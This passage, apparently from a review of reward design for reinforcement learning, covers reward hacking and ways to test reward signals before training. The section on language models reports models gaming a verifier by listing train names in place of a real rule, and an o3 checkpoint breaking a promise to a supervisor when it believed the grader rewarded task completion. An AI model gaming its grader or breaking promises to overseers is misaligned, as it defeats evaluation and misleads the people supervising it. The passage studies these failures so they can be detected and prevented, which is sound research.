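The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to, such as one a robot has learned from human demonstrations. An agent that starts DoorKey with random actions almost never opens the door, so its behaviour provides little evidence about whether the reward for opening it is right, and a strong penalty would discourage the agent from opening it at all.

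### What language models do with flawed graders

Language models now get much of their training from automated graders, and they offer some of the most detailed evidence of reward hacking. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple grader checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and retested the same answer, since a list of names then fails while a real rule still works.

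GPT-5 took the shortcut on 0.4% of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini at its highest effort on about 8%, and GPT-5 nano on 37%. Models trained without this kind of automated grading never took the shortcut. Two OLMo-3 models trained with automated grading never took it either, so such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the simple grader and one with the renaming test. With the simple grader, scores on the two tests rose together for about 250 steps and then separated. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming test as the grader, the gap stayed near zero.

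A model might also learn some concept of its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

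*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The evidence for this change comes from a single training run, so other runs may differ.

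The results on flawed graders probably apply to agents in games and robots too. An agent can learn to exploit errors that a test before training missed, sometimes only late in the run, and a stricter check can remove the incentive to do so. Reward-seeking mostly doesn't carry over, because a small network trained on MiniGrid hasn't been trained on text about graders and has no obvious way to form beliefs about them. It finds a judge's errors by trial and error, so an error in a place it never reaches does no harm. Agents built around a language model, such as LLaRP, could be an exception.

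An agent also has more chances to exploit a flawed reward than a language model answering a single question. It can return to a wrongly rewarded place many times in one episode, and in a fast simulator it can take billions of steps to find such places. A real robot gets far less practice, so it can search less for these errors, but a model can still wrongly score its near misses as successes, as in RoboReward's tests.

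### Can the errors stay small?

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for language models. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to false positives, and any hacking was already present in the model. In the other, training amplifies hacking, even when earlier data contained only a trace of it. Both could be right in different cases, since Rad and colleagues studied random errors and Egashira and colleagues studied errors that a model can learn to cause.

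Good evidence supports the optimistic view. Helff and colleagues removed a shortcut by changing the test, and Laidlaw and colleagues prevented severe failures with a penalty. Designers can also look for faults in advance, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes for automated graders. For agents, using the model's scores as a shaping potential limits the damage from wrong scores, but this requires a reliable task reward, which many robot tasks lack.

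Another approach is to update the reward as behaviour changes. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose a suitable reward for each question and, when none existed, found another reward model online or wrote a checking program. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 37.8 to 41.7 with this system and to 39.9 with GPT-5 as the only judge. With one fixed reward model, the average fell to 23.5, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.5 to 11.3. The comparison supports matching the reward to the task, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of updating rewards during training.

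RL-VLM-F and ONI collect new labels while their agents train. This helps if the old reward was wrong because its training data didn't include the new behaviour, but not if the labelling model repeats the same mistake, for example by accepting a gripper that hovers above the object.

Correcting a reward's mistakes requires information from outside the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrongly accepted answers, because average reward can rise while correctness falls. It proposes checking some answers independently and using the results to correct the training updates. In simple one-step decision problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct answers.

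## How can such a signal be tested before it is trusted?

A designer can find many faults in a reward before a long training run. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* sorts the evidence that a reward is trustworthy into five levels. The table applies these levels to the key-and-door grid.

| Level | What it requires | A test in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The software can parse the output | Check that the code uses only fields and action numbers that exist |
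| Execution | The reward runs safely on real states | Run it on every step of recorded episodes, including successful ones |
| Semantics | The reward rises with real progress | Rank good and bad episodes, and change only whether the door is open |
| Behaviour | An agent trained on it does the task | Train briefly and count how often the agent reaches the goal |
| Structure | The reward's form limits the harm of an error | Check that no failed episode can earn more than a successful one |

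A signal that passes a test at one level can still fail at another. For example, a potential-based reward keeps the best policy the same even if the potential is nonsense, so it can pass the structural test and fail the semantic one.

### Checking the code

A Python parser catches a missing bracket but accepts a program that reads a `has_key` field the environment doesn't have. A short script can reject such a program by comparing the fields it reads with the ones the environment provides.

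Passing checks on syntax, field names and action numbers shows little about a reward's quality. When Wang and colleagues used fuller prompts, every program passed these checks, yet agents trained on Haiku's first attempts succeeded only 52% of the time on KeyCorridor.

The next step is to run the code. Wang and colleagues ran each program on made-up inputs, with access to only a few basic functions, and sent any error message back to the model. Made-up inputs can miss important states. Suppose a program gives a reward of 0.1 divided by the agent's distance from the door. It crashes only when the agent stands in the open doorway, where the distance is 0. Recordings of random play would probably miss this too, because a random agent rarely opens the door. The designer needs recordings from a person or a scripted solver, and these recordings should include a dropped key and an episode that runs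 out of time.

This test should also flag infinite or unusually large rewards. If a model scores images during training, the test should cover missing images and late answers. But a program can run without errors and still reward the agent for the wrong behavior, such as walking in circles.

### Ranking good and bad episodes

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward matches a person's judgement, called the trajectory alignment coefficient. The person ranks some recorded episodes, and the reward function ranks the same episodes by their returns. The coefficient is

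σ = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ]

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q the number in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Nobody has to know the true reward to calculate it.

Suppose a program for the grid gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.2 for opening the door and 0.02 for every step forward, in addition to the 1 for reaching the goal. The table lists four episodes from best to worst, with their undiscounted returns.

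| Episode | Steps forward | With the step bonus | Without it | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 12 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Opens the door but goes no further | 40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only takes the key | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks in circles | 150 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coefficient** | | **0** | **1** | **0.71** |

The step bonus moves the circling agent from last place to first, which reverses three of the six pairs. If the designer had left that episode out, the same faulty program would have scored 1. The recordings should therefore include attempts to cheat, such as circling, holding the key forever and waiting in the doorway. The review recommends building "reward traps" like these into benchmarks.

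A correct signal can score below 1. The task's own reward, for example, scores only 0.71 because it gives every failure the same value.

The coefficient also can't show whether a shaping potential is useful. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged when all episodes share the same distribution of starting states. This prevents equivalent rewards from getting different scores, but it also gives a good potential and a useless one the same score. To test a potential, the designer has to compare its values in individual states.

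### Changing only the door

To test the signal, the designer can copy a state in which the agent stands at the door with the key, and change only whether the door is open. With the potentials used earlier, opening the door should raise the value from 0.3 to 0.6. If the program rewards events instead, the designer can compare a step on which toggling opens the door with one on which it doesn't. For a vision-language model, the test needs two images that differ only in whether the door is open. Changing the colour of the walls should make no difference.

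*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tested learned rewards with edited inputs like these and with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Some of the rewards worked in surprising ways. The paper also warns that an agent may still succeed with a reward that fails such a test, so a failure is a reason to examine the reward more closely, but it doesn't prove the reward is useless.

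Tests on recorded or edited states need no training, and RoboReward's results suggest they can help predict how training will go. But these tests cover only the situations the designer thought of, and an agent may find others.

### A short training run

The designer has to train an agent to find out what it does with the reward, and must measure success separately from that reward. In the grid, the simulator can record whether the agent reached the goal. An agent trained with the step bonus would then show a high reward but few successes.

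A trial can be too short to be informative. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the trials in their revision procedure. On DoorKey, final success averaged 67% with trials of 300 episodes, 100% with 500 and 98% with 800. On KeyCorridor, the harder task, the averages were 49%, 40% and 100%. These are rough estimates from three runs per setting, but only the longest trials gave consistently good results on KeyCorridor.

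The agent's skill at the time of the trial also matters. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made copies of each of their partly trained agents, which controlled a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. They trained the copies briefly on three different rewards and compared them on a common measure of success. They repeated this to see whether the same reward kept producing the best results.

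After 500 training updates, the agent was still too weak for any reward to win reliably. After 1,000, one reward won every repeat if the copies of the agent trained for at least 200 more updates. After 1,500, one reward always won trials of 100 updates, but another always won trials of 400. A reward that wins every short trial can therefore still be the wrong one for a long run.

If a trial fails, the reward may be bad, or the agent may have failed to learn from a good one. One control is to train another agent with the same settings on a hand-written reward known to work. If that agent also fails, the training is the more likely cause.

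Success doesn't prove that the reward is right, because many rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes an agent that behaves well until its usual destination becomes unreachable, and then heads for the worst of the remaining places. Similarly, suppose the goal square is always in the bottom right corner and the program rewards the agent for reaching that corner. The agent will succeed every time until the goal is moved. Testing with the key, door and goal in new places would catch this fault, but no set of layouts can rule out every fault of this kind.

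### Limiting the damage from an error

Tests will miss some errors, so it helps to choose a form of reward that limits the effect of those errors, though each option has a drawback.

The designer can cap the total shaping reward in an episode, but the cap has to take discounting into account. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the hundredth step is worth about 0.37 at the start. A cap of 0.5 would therefore still let an agent gain more by collecting bonuses early and never finishing, while a cap of 0.3 would prevent this. A cap also weakens the guidance, because an agent that has used up its 0.3 by walking in circles gets nothing extra for opening the door.

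Using the signal in potential-based form keeps errors in the potential from changing which policy is best, but it requires a reliable task reward, and a misleading potential can still make learning very slow.

The designer can gradually reduce the language model's reward to 0 during training, so that the agent finishes training on the task's reward alone. If this reward fades before the agent first reaches the goal, the agent must again search for it by chance. Changing the reward also makes the agent's value estimates outdated.

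On the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues switched agents abruptly from a detailed hand-written reward to one closer to the real objective. The final success score was 0.163, compared with 0.022 for agents that trained only on the later reward. Doubling the length of the first phase lowered the score to 0.089, and smoothing the switch with a shaping reward based on the agent's earlier value estimates lowered it to 0.036. The timing and method of the switch both affected the score, and the best schedule differed between sets of rewards.

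**Human review.** People can read reward code, but they can't easily predict what an agent will do with it. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small test task. When they had the alignment coefficient as well as the function, they were 41% more likely to pick one that produced good agents.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), another 11 people set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also received the coefficient. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target 63% of the time with the coefficient and 20% without it. The groups were small and results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both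 groups made many adjustments, averaging 44 with the coefficient and 50 without.

**Falling back on the task's reward.** A judge could also decline to score an image when something blocks the view or the objects are unfamiliar. The review suggests that the system then weaken the shaping reward, ask for another image or use only the task's reward. The agent therefore gets less help in unfamiliar situations, which may be where it needs help most.

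### Giving the baseline the same budget

Suppose a language model writes 20 reward programs and an agent trains on each for one million steps. A new agent then trains for another million on the best program. Producing that agent takes 21 million steps, compared with one million for an agent trained on one hand-written reward. A graph of only the two final runs would leave out the 20 million steps used to choose the program.

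The baseline can use the same 21 million steps in different ways. One is to train a single agent on the hand-written reward for all of them, which tests whether the advantage comes from extra training. Another is to try 20 versions of the hand-written program with different weights and then train a new agent on the best, which tests whether the advantage comes from searching. As with Eureka's 400 candidates, only the second comparison can show what the language model's ideas add to the search.

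Extra training can make a large difference. On the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues gave agents trained only on the later reward as many extra steps as their method used for trials. These agents' average peak score rose from 0.215 to 0.339, close to the method's 0.389, but their final score stayed at about 0.02, compared with 0.163 for the method. Extra training could therefore explain most of the method's advantage in peak score, but not its advantage in final score.

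A fast simulator can run the 20 million search steps in less than half an hour, but on ReWiND's real robot they would take more than 16 days without a break. If 100 later agents use the same reward, the search adds only 200,000 steps per agent.

The review recommends reporting the resources used in four separate categories: queries to the model, the search for a reward, the final training and human work. Twenty programs need at least 20 queries, but failed attempts can add many more. Wang and colleagues had to reject 29 revisions from DeepSeek V4 Pro before they had valid code for all their runs. Human work includes rewriting prompts, watching videos and discarding implausible programs. If a person corrects the model's reward five times, whoever writes the baseline reward should get a similar chance to revise it.

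### Reporting the spread and the selection

Results vary because the model writes different programs and because training involves chance. Training ten agents on one program measures only the variation from training, which can itself be large. In the cabinet experiments, eight agents trained on the same reward had peak scores from 0.000 to 0.689.

To measure both kinds of variation in the example, a researcher could repeat the whole search five times and train five new agents on each chosen reward. This would take 5 × 20 + 25 = 125 million steps. A researcher with less compute could train on every combination of a few programs and a few seeds, as Wang and colleagues did, which would at least show which source of variation is larger. Reports should also include the programs that crashed or needed repair, because users will have to deal with them too.

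The data used to choose a reward should be separate from the data used to report how good it is. If 20 candidates are compared on the same 50 grid layouts, the winner may score best partly because it happens to suit those layouts, so the final test should use new layouts and new training seeds. Wu and colleagues chose their schedule on one set of seeds, fixed it, and reported results on another. Dropping weak agents early, as Q-shaping did, creates a similar problem if the baseline keeps all of its agents.

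A second measure of success is also useful. If the search selects rewards by how often the agent reaches the goal, for example, people could watch the final agents and rate their behaviour. This might reveal a fault in the selection measure, like the one that accepted a thrown package.

### When there is no measure of success

Some goals, such as driving politely or moving naturally, have no simple test of success. Researchers mostly propose using people's judgements instead. In REvolve, as the review describes it, people assess the trained agents' behaviour, and a language model uses their comments to change and combine reward programs. The search for better rewards then depends on how careful and consistent those people are.

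The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues also used the alignment coefficient as an objective for training a reward model on rankings of episodes. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this produced more distinct driving styles than the standard method of learning from comparisons. A designer who trains a reward on some rankings needs to keep others for testing, since the reward will agree with the ones it was trained on.

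If even recording episodes is expensive or dangerous, people or a model can compare imagined ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests this on problems in pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. Language models first define a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown. The system then makes up pairs of outcomes, and people or a model choose the better one in each pair. One outcome might have fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown, and the other more cases under a mild one. The system uses these choices to calculate a weight for each feature.

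The resulting rewards agreed with the true ones better than reward code that a model wrote directly, even when the comparisons came from a language model that had read a description of the objectives. When a model was asked for code, giving it an extremely detailed description of the reward often worked no better than giving it none, so rewards written from a careful specification still need to be tested.

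Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured agreement on 500 episodes from agents trained on the true reward. These episodes probably include few attempts to exploit the new reward, like the set of grid episodes without the circling agent.

A designer who already has a trusted reward can compare a new one with it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests making this comparison on stored data before deployment and, if the overall difference is large, inspecting the cases where the two rewards differ. A small difference is reassuring only if the old reward was right and the stored data resemble what the new agent will do.
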